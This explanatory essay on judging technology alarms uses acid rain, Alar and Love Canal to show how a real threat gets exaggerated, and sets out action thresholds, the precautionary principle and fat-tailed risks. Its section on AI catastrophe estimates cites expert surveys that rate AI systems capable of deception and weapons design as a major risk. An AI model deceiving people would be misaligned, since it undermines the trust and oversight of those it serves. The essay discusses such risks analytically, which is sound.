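# Threats that are both real and exaggerated: how to judge alarms in technology policy

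## How a threat can be real and exaggerated at once

A technology alarm is a public claim that a technology does or will do harm. Governments, firms and private people usually have to judge such claims before the evidence is complete, so they may act on an empty warning or ignore a correct one. Many people who raise alarms exaggerate a real harm, which makes their warnings only partly correct. Acid rain, one of the best-known environmental alarms of the 1980s, is a well-documented example.

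Acid rain forms when sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from coal-burning power stations and vehicles, react in the air with water and oxygen. The acids fall in rain, snow and fog or as dry particles, often hundreds of miles from the source. *Acid Rain* (1981), the first article in a three-part series in the West German news magazine Der Spiegel, reported a prediction by the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich that "the first great forests" would die out within five years and that it was too late to save them. According to *Acid Test* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason that sides with the sceptics, the National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1981 that the number of acid-dead lakes in the United States would more than double by 1990.

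The large forests did not die when Ulrich had predicted, and some critics concluded there had never been much to fear. Reason's article described utilities spending billions on "a problem that doesn't exist". Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite two 1990s books whose authors held that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. Hansen and Tickner re-examined 88 alleged false alarms and classified acid rain as a real risk.

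Their evidence came from the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which Congress set up in 1980 to settle the matter and which spent more than half a billion dollars in its first ten years. The program's *NAPAP Biennial Report to Congress* (1998) found strong evidence that acid deposition was a primary cause of only one kind of significant forest damage, the decline of red spruce high in the mountains of the East. The program's scientists had detected no significant harm to the health of southern pine forests. Eastern hardwoods seemed generally healthy, though nobody had monitored them widely enough to confirm it. Crops were fine, and the sulfur and nitrogen in the rain even fertilized them slightly.

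Acid rain was killing high-elevation spruce in the United States, but it was wrong to say that it was killing the country's forests in general. *Acid Rain*, a 1990 article by Kulp, the programme's former research director, put the high-elevation red spruce forests at less than 0.01 percent of the forested land east of the Mississippi. The Hubbard Brook Research Foundation later reported wider damage, finding that acid deposition had contributed to the decline of red spruce throughout the eastern states and of sugar maple in parts of Pennsylvania.

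### The separate claims inside a warning

When the programme's director, James Mahoney, presented its final draft report in 1990, he rejected both the people who saw "a flat-out crisis" and those who saw no problem at all. Both camps welcomed the report anyway. The Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reports that the president of the National Coal Association found in it strong evidence that there was time for cheaper measures, while an official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it clearly established the link between sulfur emissions and damage. Both statements can be true, because he was talking about how fast the damage comes and she was talking about what causes it.

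Someone who raises an alarm usually claims that a hazard exists, that it causes harm by a particular route, that the harm is likely, that it is large, that it will come soon, that it will fall on certain people or places, and that some proposed response would help. Each of these claims can be true or false separately.

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely it is to do so. The gas in a kitchen pipe is a hazard even if the pipe never leaks. Sulfur dioxide is also a hazard, and neither side in the acid rain dispute denied that it makes rain more acidic.

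It is harder to establish how acid pollution harms trees, but the programme's scientists traced the steps for red spruce. Mountaintop cloud water holds two to five times as much sulfur, nitrogen and acid as rain does, and the needles collect it as the wind blows the clouds past. The acid makes the tree less tolerant of cold, frost then kills the new needles, and after enough bad winters the crown thins and the tree may die. Kulp had doubted this because spruce seedlings on a Virginia mountain showed no effect from the clouds over two growing seasons. But in another two-season experiment, which the Bangor Daily News reported, seedlings left in acid rain and unfiltered air suffered freezing damage at temperatures 2 to 5 degrees Celsius warmer than the other seedlings did.

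Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked for the programme, argued that acid soils and vegetation, rather than rain, made the lakes of New York's Adirondack Mountains acid. He said logging had temporarily made the lakes hospitable to trout, and that they turned acid again after it stopped in 1915. Researchers could test this because lake mud preserves the remains of algae, and different species live at different acidities. Schindler (1992), in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, reports that most of the Adirondack lakes that were already somewhat acid became more so during the twentieth century, and that the timing matched acid rain rather than changes in land use. But many of the acidic lakes in Florida, the state with the highest share of them, are naturally acid.

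Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. A corroded gas joint under a sleeping family is a far greater risk than the same joint in an empty shed, though the hazard is identical. Risk can therefore fall while the hazard stays the same. Sulfur dioxide can acidify rain as readily as it could in 1981, but ECOnews' *Sulfur dioxide levels now meet the EPA's tougher acid rain standard* (2026) reports that all 292 American monitors with complete data meet the limit that the EPA set in 2024. The risk could rise again. Bradley's *Could acid rain return to the Adirondacks and Lake George?* (2026) reports that a local conservation group has held a public discussion of whether recent rollbacks of clean-air rules might bring acid rain back.

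The last claim, that the response would help, can be false even when the earlier claims are true. *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of countries that prepared for a real coming war by building huge battleships when they needed aircraft carriers. The response to acid rain worked better. Congress capped sulfur emissions from power stations in 1990, and the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (2011) found them 64 percent lower by 2009, at a cost of about $3 billion a year, less than half the early estimates. It put the health benefits at $170 billion to $430 billion for 2010 alone, mostly from fewer fine particles in the air. Those figures come from federal agencies assessing a federal policy, and the benefits depend on the money value that economists give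 to an avoided early death. Still, the low estimate is more than fifty times the cost, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if the estimate were far too high. Forests and lakes gained less, and many sensitive ones were unlikely to recover without further cuts in emissions. The policy was worth its cost mainly because it protected people's lungs, which had figured much less in the public alarm than dying trees.

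### Overstating and understating

People can stretch or shrink almost any of these claims, and in the acid rain dispute they did both.

The obvious way to exaggerate a real threat is to overstate its size. The German alarm about acid rain covered whole forests, while the firmest American evidence concerned a few mountain ridges. The American programme made the opposite error through its choice of cut-off. Its interim report of 1987 counted lakes as damaged only below pH 5, although, as Schindler points out, studies had already found biological damage beginning below pH 6. Lower pH means more acid, and each whole step is a tenfold change. In an experimental lake in Canada, Schindler had seen 30 to 35 percent of the species disappear as the pH fell from 6.5 to 5.05, yet the programme's rule would have counted that lake as undamaged. In Kulp's own survey figures, 2 percent of the Adirondack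 lake area lay below pH 5 and 10 percent below pH 6, so the higher cut-off gives five times as much damaged area. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as damage, since Kulp was thinking of sport fish, most of which tolerate water above pH 5.5, and Schindler of everything that lives in the lake.

A writer can exaggerate a threat's likelihood by turning a possibility into a forecast. Der Spiegel's reporters wrote that half of the West German forest stock would be in danger over the long term if one botanist's fear about spruce proved right, but the series ran under the title "The Forest is Dying", which dropped the condition. Writers can also understate the likelihood by leaving out evidence. In 1987 the leaders of the US acid rain programme announced that the damage was not likely to worsen significantly. Schindler complains that they omitted the studies showing that lakes had been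 growing more acid through the century. He had fought with the programme, and his tone reflects that, but his complaint fits what the press reported at the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*, environmental groups attacked the summary as a distortion of the three volumes of science it was based on, and did not criticise the volumes.

Ulrich's five-year forecast exaggerated the speed of the harm. The opposite mistake is to treat slow harm as no harm. Kulp relied on experiments in which tree seedlings grew normally under simulated acid rain for up to three seasons. The programme's scientists later expected the main harm in southern pine forests to come through the soil, as acid washed out calcium and other nutrients over decades. Pine saplings typically grew better in the short run, and even a careful three-year experiment cannot detect harm that takes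 decades to appear.

A crude comparison can easily inflate the number of people affected. Der Spiegel reported that parts of industrial Duisburg had up to four times as much chronic bronchitis as rural areas, and attributed the difference mainly to sulfur dioxide. But the comparison ignores differences in jobs and smoking between city and country people. Counting only within one country can easily understate the number affected. Schindler notes that the American assessment left out Canada, where acidified lakes numbered in the hundreds of thousands rather than the thousands.

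People can overstate or understate how certain a threat is even when all their numbers are right. The United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987, quoted in Bjørn Lomborg's *Acid rain and forest death*, stated flatly that "in Europe, acid precipitation kills forests" while scientists were still arguing about the cause. By Schindler's account, American officials used the slogan "not enough is known" to justify putting off any controls. Both claims obscured what people knew, which was a good deal about acid rain's effects on lakes and rather little about its effects on trees.

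### False alarms, missed threats and the word "real"

A false alarm is a warning that people acted on, or widely believed, although the threat was absent or far smaller than claimed. For example, firefighters might empty a street over a smell of gas and then find a blocked drain. A missed threat is a real threat that people ignored or acted on too late. For example, tenants might report a smell of gas for a week while the landlord does nothing, until the flat explodes.

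The same warning can exaggerate one danger and understate another. With acid rain, the prediction that great forests would be gone by 1986 was a false alarm, but the lakes between pH 5 and pH 6, which the programme left out of its count for years, look more like a missed threat. Hansen and Tickner apply a stricter test for what they call a regulatory false positive. Regulators must have acted, and later science must show with at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 percent, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They classed acid rain as a real risk because it had been proven to damage one sensitive type of forest. That evidence rebuts the claim that the threat was imaginary, but not the claim, made by many critics, that it was a hundredth of its advertised size.

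Much of the quarrel arises because people who ask whether a threat is real are usually also asking whether anybody should do something about it. Krug thought acid rain was a nuisance and not a catastrophe. Reason's writer turned this into a problem that does not exist, although a nuisance does exist. The writer seems to have meant that acid rain was not worth billions of dollars, which is a judgement about costs and may be right or wrong whatever the state of the spruce. One of the researchers on the frost experiment separated the two questions. He told the Bangor Daily News that the importance of the findings "depends on your point of view". They might concern somebody who likes high-elevation forests, but they were of no consequence for timber, which comes from lower down. A hiker and a logger can agree on every measurement and still want different policies. A further question is how probable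 a threat must be before a given response is worth its cost, which is called the action threshold.

Later judgments of the acid rain alarm show the same mixture. Mother Jones' *50 Years After Its Discovery, Acid Rain Has Lessons for Climate Change* (2013) quotes the writer Matt Ridley, who called the episode a "minor environmental nuisance somewhat abated". The article concedes that the feared widespread deforestation may not have happened, but argues that the sight of browning trees helped bring about a law with clear benefits. Ridley and the article largely agree about the forests but disagree about whether the law was worth having, so evidence of forest damage alone will not settle their dispute.

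A warning that joins seven claims is false as a whole if any one of them is false, but finding the false one doesn't directly show whether the other six are true. Ulrich's date could be wrong by decades or centuries without changing the frost damage to spruce. The same logic limits what people raising the alarm can claim, since dead spruce on a ridge did not prove that the forests below were dying.

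Some of the claims do depend on others, however, especially on the claim about the route by which the harm occurs. If Krug had been right that soils, not rain, acidified the Adirondack lakes, estimates of the harm acid rain did to them would have fallen sharply, and cutting emissions would not have brought the fish back. That would have weakened the case for controls far more than a wrong forecast of how fast the damage would occur. But evidence from the lake mud contradicted him. A bad forecast is still a reason to check the forecaster's other claims more carefully, but it is not a substitute for checking them.

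Applied to acid rain, mainly in the United States, the division comes out as follows.

| Claim | What people warned | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sulfur and nitrogen gases make rain acid | True |
| Route | Acid kills trees and fish | True for high-elevation spruce and many eastern lakes; false for crops |
| Likelihood | Damage will spread widely | Overstated for most forests; understated for lakes in 1987 |
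| Size | Whole forests will die | False; the damage was severe in small areas |
| Speed | Within about five years | False; soils lose nutrients over decades |
| To whom | Everyone who depends on forests | Mainly sensitive mountains and lakes, and people breathing fine particles |
| Response | Cutting emissions will help | True, and cheaper than forecast; recovery of forests and lakes is incomplete |

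## How sure to be before acting

The action threshold comes from comparing what a response costs with what it saves. Suppose a response costs C, and the money is gone whether or not the threat turns out to be real. If the threat is real and nobody responds, the loss is L. The response averts a share e of that loss, where e is 0 for a useless response and 1 for complete protection. If the threat has probability p, then responding averts p × e × L on average. That is worth more than C when

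p > C / (e × L)

If a response costs 2 and would avert 80 percent of a loss of 100 (an e of 0.8), the threshold for acting is 2/80, or 2.5 percent. If a town receives 40 warnings, each with a 2.5 percent chance of being true, responding to all of them costs 80. On average one warning is real, and responding to it averts a loss of 80, so the town breaks even despite responding to 39 false alarms for each real threat. At any higher probability, it comes out ahead.

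The formula is a simplification. C has to include any harm the response itself does, and the comparison assumes a choice between acting now and never acting, although waiting for better evidence can be worth something too. The formula also treats a loss of 100 as exactly fifty times as bad as a loss of 2, but most people give large losses more weight than that. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, though the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. Someone with that attitude should enter L at more than its money value, which lowers the threshold a little.

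### The smoke detector principle

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to explain why panic, pain and vomiting so often occur when nothing is wrong. An animal hears a noise that may come from a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying put when there is a lion does harm equal to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent, and at that level there is no lion in 99 of every 100 escapes. Nesse named the principle after smoke detectors because people put up with frequent minor annoyances from them to avoid a possible catastrophe.

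The 99 percent figure holds only for noises at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all escapes. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse worked through a case in which failing to respond to a real danger does 1,000 times as much harm as the defence itself. If real dangers and harmless events produce cues equally often, about half of all responses are false alarms. If only one cue in ten comes from a real danger, 89 percent of responses are false alarms. He found no measurements of this kind for any animal, so the numbers only illustrate the logic.

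To prove that somebody is too easily alarmed, one has to show that their responses do more harm than they prevent. A high share of false alarms isn't enough. Nesse suspects, though he offers no calculation, that the ban on parking beside fire hydrants does more harm than it prevents. The chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000, and the lost parking adds up over decades.

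Many responses come in degrees. Coughing twice an hour does a lot against a chest infection, while coughing four times an hour uses twice the energy and probably doesn't help twice as much. With responses like this, one should add effort until the burden of the next unit equals the harm it averts multiplied by the probability of the threat. At that point, the total burden need not equal the remaining harm. In one of Nesse's examples, each unit of effort adds a burden of 0.05, and the remaining harm is 1 divided by the sum of the effort and 0.1, so doing nothing leaves a harm of 10. The best effort is about 4.4 units, which has a total burden of 0.22 and leaves a harm of 0.22. If starting the response adds a fixed burden of 1, the best effort is still 4.4 units, but the total burden is more than five times the remaining harm.

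People rarely know exactly how much effort is best, and in this example too much is better than too little. Falling three units short adds about five times as much to the total cost as going three units over. With fever, too high is riskier than too low, because seizures become likely above a certain temperature.

### What exaggeration does to the decision

Suppose the true loss is 100 but somebody claims it is 1,000. With the same response, the threshold for acting falls from 2.5 percent to 0.25 percent. A threat with a probability of 1 percent then seems worth responding to, but the response costs 2 and averts only 0.8 on average, a net loss of 1.2. Overstating the probability tenfold has the same effect, because only the product of p and L matters.

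Exaggerating the loss tenfold changes the decision only if the true probability lies between 0.25 and 2.5 percent. At 10 percent the response is worthwhile without the exaggeration, and at 0.1 percent even the inflated loss doesn't justify it. So proving that a warning was ten times too strong doesn't prove that acting on it was wrong. The forecasts of dying forests were badly exaggerated, but American sulfur controls still paid for themselves many times over, mostly by protecting people's lungs.

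Overstating the cost of the response has the opposite effect. If C is really 2 but the industry that would have to pay says it is 20, the threshold rises to 25 percent. People will then ignore a threat with a probability of 10 percent, even though spending 2 would avert an average loss of 8. The acid rain controls cost less than half the early estimates, so anyone who relied on those estimates set a threshold more than twice as high as it should have been.

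Which error is worse depends on the cost of the response and the harm it would prevent. With a cost of 2, a false alarm wastes 2 and a missed threat gives up a net saving of 78. If the response meant closing an industry at a cost of 60, a false alarm would waste 60, a missed threat would give up only 20, and the threshold for acting would be 75 percent. Misjudging the harm matters less when the response can be scaled up or down. On Nesse's curve, someone who overstates the harm tenfold makes about three times the best effort, and someone who understates it tenfold makes less than a third of it. Either way, the total cost is about 75 percent above the minimum.

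### Trading one error for the other

Lowering the threshold reduces missed threats but increases false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are about real threats, and its analysts score each one. Scores for the real threats average 1 with weak evidence and 2 with better evidence, while scores for the other 900 average 0. Each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The last column uses the costs from the earlier example.

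| Evidence | Agency acts on scores above | Real threats missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 50 | 143 | 6,400 |
| Weak | 0 | 16 | 450 | 4,300 |
| Better | 1 | 16 | 143 | 3,700 |

With weak evidence, the agency can cut false alarms to 143 or missed threats to 16, but not both. Its cheapest policy is to act on about 850 of the 1,000 warnings, which costs 3,900, barely less than acting on all of them. With the better evidence, the cheapest policy costs 3,200. It produces 355 false alarms and misses four threats, compared with 750 false alarms and two or three missed threats under the weak evidence. Misses rise slightly because it is now cheaper to ignore warnings with low scores, which are rarely real threats.

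The algae in the mud of Adirondack lakes were better evidence of this kind. They let people tell whether acid rain or changes in land use had made the lakes acidic, which more caution or scepticism could not have done.

### Whether scientists should set the bar

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of something toxic than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves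 the question in that form.

The usual objection is that scientists need only report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 percent, and so has made the same kind of judgment. That seems right, since somebody has to decide when to stop checking. But reporting a probability is still good practice. A regulator can use a figure of 3 percent whether their threshold for acting is 1 percent or 10 percent, while "this is dangerous" is useful only to people who share the speaker's threshold.

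A warning that combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be can also lead listeners to count the stakes twice. A scientist might think there is a 5 percent chance that a chemical causes cancer and call it dangerous because cancer is so serious. A listener who takes this to mean that the chemical probably causes cancer, and then weighs how serious cancer is, will act on much weaker evidence than either of them intended.

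David Gee, who wrote the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, thinks that scientists tend to set the bar too high for public policy. He argues that timely action needs less evidence than establishing a cause does, and he lists this gap among the reasons for decades of delay over known hazards. Governments took more than 40 years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to apply what scientists were learning about smoking and lung cancer. By contrast, he says, regulators acted promptly on a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, a raw material for plastics and a pesticide after four to seven cases of very rare cancers or of lowered sperm counts. But a handful of cases of a very rare disease can be strong evidence, because chance alone would produce so few, and these three are therefore not clear examples of a low bar.

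### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties rest on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments need not wait for proof of harm before preventing it. Its versions imply very different thresholds for acting. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 dropped the condition that the damage be serious, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A European conference on the seas went further, declaring that even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is sufficiently serious.

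Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he regards as truisms. He thinks they are still useful because some people demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any costly steps on global warming until we were sure it was a problem.

Cass Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones. When the American government considered cutting the arsenic limit in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, the change was estimated to cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives a year, which works out to between about $40 million and less than $2 million per life. The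 head of the EPA also worried that the cost would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. Since both the old limit and the new one could harm health, a principle that forbids any possible health risk would forbid both.

People who use the strong version ignore C in the formula. They set a threshold near zero for the hazards of a new activity and never do the same calculation for the hazards of stopping it.

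A better argument for leaning towards caution comes from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in a passage reprinted in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026). They compare an option whose consequences people understand with one that may bring surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. This is a reason to use a larger L for poorly understood technologies. But the argument depends on most surprises being unpleasant, which won't be true everywhere, and a well-understood option can be deadly too. Coal isn't safer than nuclear power just because people understand the harm from burning it far better than they understand nuclear power's remote risks.

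Sunstein suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a legal limit. This follows from the formula, because cheaper responses have lower thresholds. Suppose a warning label costs 0.1 and averts a fifth of a loss of 100. It is worth having if the probability of the loss is at least 0.5 percent. A ban that costs 2 and averts four fifths of the loss has a threshold of 2.5 percent if the alternative is doing nothing. If the alternative is the label, the ban has to justify its extra cost of 1.9 by the extra 60 it averts, so its threshold rises to about 3.2 percent.

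The principle is of little help when nobody can tell whether a probability is above or below the threshold. According to *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), AI systems that might be sentient pose this problem, because any precautionary rule needs a cut-off and no one can confidently place a given system above or below it. If the plausible range is 0.5 to 20 percent, the label is justified throughout. The ban is justified over only most of the range, so the case for it depends on where in the range one thinks the probability lies.

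### Tiny chances of vast losses

As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so a large enough loss seems to justify any response. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that shows an extreme case. A stranger asks for $10 and says he will otherwise use magic to do enormous harm. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a trillion. He then says the harm will be worth $20 trillion, and by the formula you should pay him. If you lower your estimate of the probability, he can claim a greater harm, so that by the formula you should still pay.

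The mistake is to hold the probability fixed while the claimed harm grows. Anybody can add zeros to a threat, so each extra zero should make it less believable. If the probability falls as fast as the harm rises, their product never grows. You also have no more reason to think that paying will prevent the harm than that it will cause it, so e is zero on average. Nesse calls the smoke detector principle "a biological version of Pascal's Wager", the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet at any odds. But unlike the odds in the wager, the frequency of lion attacks on impalas can be counted, and running away from a lion does help.

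The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, made a more serious argument from small probabilities. Scientists have only limited data for estimating how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they can't rule out extreme values. As a result, the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. In Weitzman's model, the probability falls as a power of the disaster's size, while the damage to welfare rises exponentially. Because the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks, the model sets no upper limit on what society should give up now to have a little more in the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

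Assuming a limit to how bad things can get makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows. Weitzman's rough guess was that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5 percent chance of more than 10 degrees Celsius of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20, figures he called "wildly uncertain". He admitted that taking the theorem too literally could freeze all progress, and that proposed solutions such as nuclear power and geoengineering have fat tails of their own. But he thought it wrong to treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero. He also thought the theorem mattered less for genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, which gives some reason to expect limited damage.

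In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a hit had a million zeros after the decimal point. Another is that warming has no upper limit. Nordhaus used ice cores to argue that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is probably below about 12 degrees.

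He also looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that severe falls were common, but that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to hold unless people were so averse to losses that halving their income made an extra dollar at least 16 times as valuable to them. Economists normally observe less aversion than that. This is the weakest part of his reply, because Weitzman was worried about disasters outside all experience, and a record of past disasters can't contain one.

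Nordhaus points out that if an asteroid is so large that nothing could stop it, its size has no bearing on what to do. How sure we need to be before acting depends on e × L, where L is the loss and e is the fraction of it that the response would avert. People who warn of vast losses often leave out e. Nordhaus also describes a practical check, using the example of how far from a fault line to allow building. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century might choose 100 metres. They can then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. Usually the distance soon stops changing much, and then the extreme cases don't matter much. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the decision depends on guesses about events that nobody has seen.

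### Estimates of AI catastrophe

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI catastrophes are especially hard to estimate because analysts can't list everything that might go wrong. It warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

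The authors expect this to reduce overreaction as well as complacency. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. If a plan like that has five steps and each has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, given the earlier ones, the whole plan has a chance of about 0.24 percent. A vivid story makes people forget this multiplication. But the total risk is the chance that any of many possible stories happens, so a low figure for one shouldn't be very reassuring. The method is so far a proposal with a mathematical model behind it.

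Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. Assuming nobody takes further precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 on average at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. Even assuming practical precautions, the average estimate for each of the 24 was above 5 percent.

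Taken at face value, these estimates would imply a more than 90 percent chance of at least one AI catastrophe by late 2030 if the 24 risks were independent. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied chance is lower, though it can't be below the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. An average can also hide disagreement. If a fifth of the experts said 90 percent and the rest said 4 percent, the average would be nearly the same as if everyone said 21 percent.

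The definition of catastrophe causes a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these numbers, because the experts' 21.5 percent covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and would avert half the loss. For a $100 billion loss, the threshold is 40 percent, so 21.5 percent is too low to justify the precaution. For a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the loss is $10 trillion and the threshold is 0.4 percent. Cheap precautions are easier to judge. One that costs $1 billion and averts half of a $100 billion loss has a threshold of 2 percent, so it would be worth having even if the experts had overstated the danger tenfold.

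## How real dangers get overstated

Most people who exaggerate a danger are exaggerating a real one. The exaggeration usually builds up as a finding passes from researchers to campaigners, reporters and legislators, each of whom may leave something out.

Alar was a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In January 1989 its manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year safety study. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) reports that rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar had no more tumours than usual, but rodents given high doses of UDMH, a carcinogen that makes up about 1 percent of Alar, had more. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from these results and estimated that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would get cancer, about 1 in 4,200 of those exposed.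 The television programme 60 Minutes then called Alar "the most potent cancer-causing chemical in our food supply", in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. By then the story left out that the tumours were in rodents given high doses and that the study was unfinished.

The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000, and later at 1 in 250,000, a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. But shops and schools had already removed apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. At the EPA's later figure, there would have been roughly 80 to 100 cancers among the same children, a small but real risk. A United Nations panel thought even that estimate was too high. Two defenders of the campaign still maintained in 1998 that it had rested on solid science. Most of the damage came from the panic, and a quiet withdrawal might have been worth its cost, since growers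 soon found substitutes.

The warning about Love Canal led to an act of Congress. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in the abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and then sold the site to the school board for a dollar. Builders put up houses around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and officials found carcinogens in nearby basements at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner nevertheless called the site a "great and imminent peril", and the state agreed to move 239 families.

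Lois Gibbs, who led the Love Canal homeowners' association, urged her neighbours to report every suspected symptom, even a rise from three pimples to five. This method produces a long list in any neighbourhood, and only a comparison with similar streets elsewhere can show whether the list is unusually long. In 1980 somebody leaked a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could say whether 11 was a high number, but the New York Times reported the finding on its front page before the EPA's reviewers had checked the study. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this did not change the government's response. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families, and later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five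 years for cleaning up waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had shown a significant risk to anyone at Love Canal. But a later study, *Reproductive Outcomes among Former Love Canal Residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011), found about 40 percent more premature births than expected among babies born in the area before the evacuation, though the margin of error ranged from almost no excess to a 90 percent excess.

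### The availability cascade

The economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call the process behind these episodes an availability cascade. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

In their illustration, Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has no information about it and believes Ames. Cotton would have dismissed Ames alone, but he takes two people seriously. Douglas sees three worried neighbours and joins them without checking. Four people now believe that the dump is dangerous, and their only evidence is whatever Ames had at the start. None of them was foolish, since relying on other people is often the best a busy person can do.

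Concern for reputation adds to the effect. Suppose that Cotton privately doubts the story but goes along with it because he doesn't want to look callous. Douglas then counts him as a believer. As fewer people voice doubts, the remaining doubters start to wonder whether they have missed something obvious. Meanwhile, the growing number of worried people attracts reporters. Their stories make the danger come to mind more easily, which worries more people.

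A cascade requires people who differ in how easily they are persuaded, so that each person who is convinced can help convince the next. It also requires a public with little information of its own, which can also make the resulting belief fragile. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants who heard a group of actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line went along with it about a third of the time. When one actor disagreed with the others, participants went along far less often.

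Hearing a claim repeatedly can have the same effect as hearing it from more people who believe it. The Natural Resources Defense Council planned its Alar campaign so that ordinary people would hear the message from many outlets within a short time. But ten newspapers that rely on one press release supply only one piece of evidence. Suppose a threat has a 2 percent chance of being real, and a report of it is three times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it is not. (This ratio of three is called the likelihood ratio.) One report should raise the chance to about 6 percent. Somebody who hears the same report five times and treats each hearing as independent will triple the odds five times and arrive at 83 percent. That mistake alone would be enough to close the industry in the earlier example, where the threshold for acting was 75 percent.

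Officials can also go along with a cascade they don't believe in. When TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York in 1996 and killed 230 people, many Americans suspected a bomb. Kuran and Sunstein say there are signs that the officials concerned did not, but that saying so would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed extra security measures within 45 days, at a direct cost of about $400 million a year. In 2000 investigators attributed the crash to an explosion in a fuel tank.

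Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect civil servants from sudden public demands and to give the public an accessible database of scientific information about risks. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) criticised Sunstein's reliance on expert cost-benefit analysis. It argued that decisions about risk also endorse some people's values over others', and that the process for making them should respect disagreement over values as well as the evidence. This is a fair point about how to use a risk estimate, but it doesn't make the campaigners' Alar figure more accurate.

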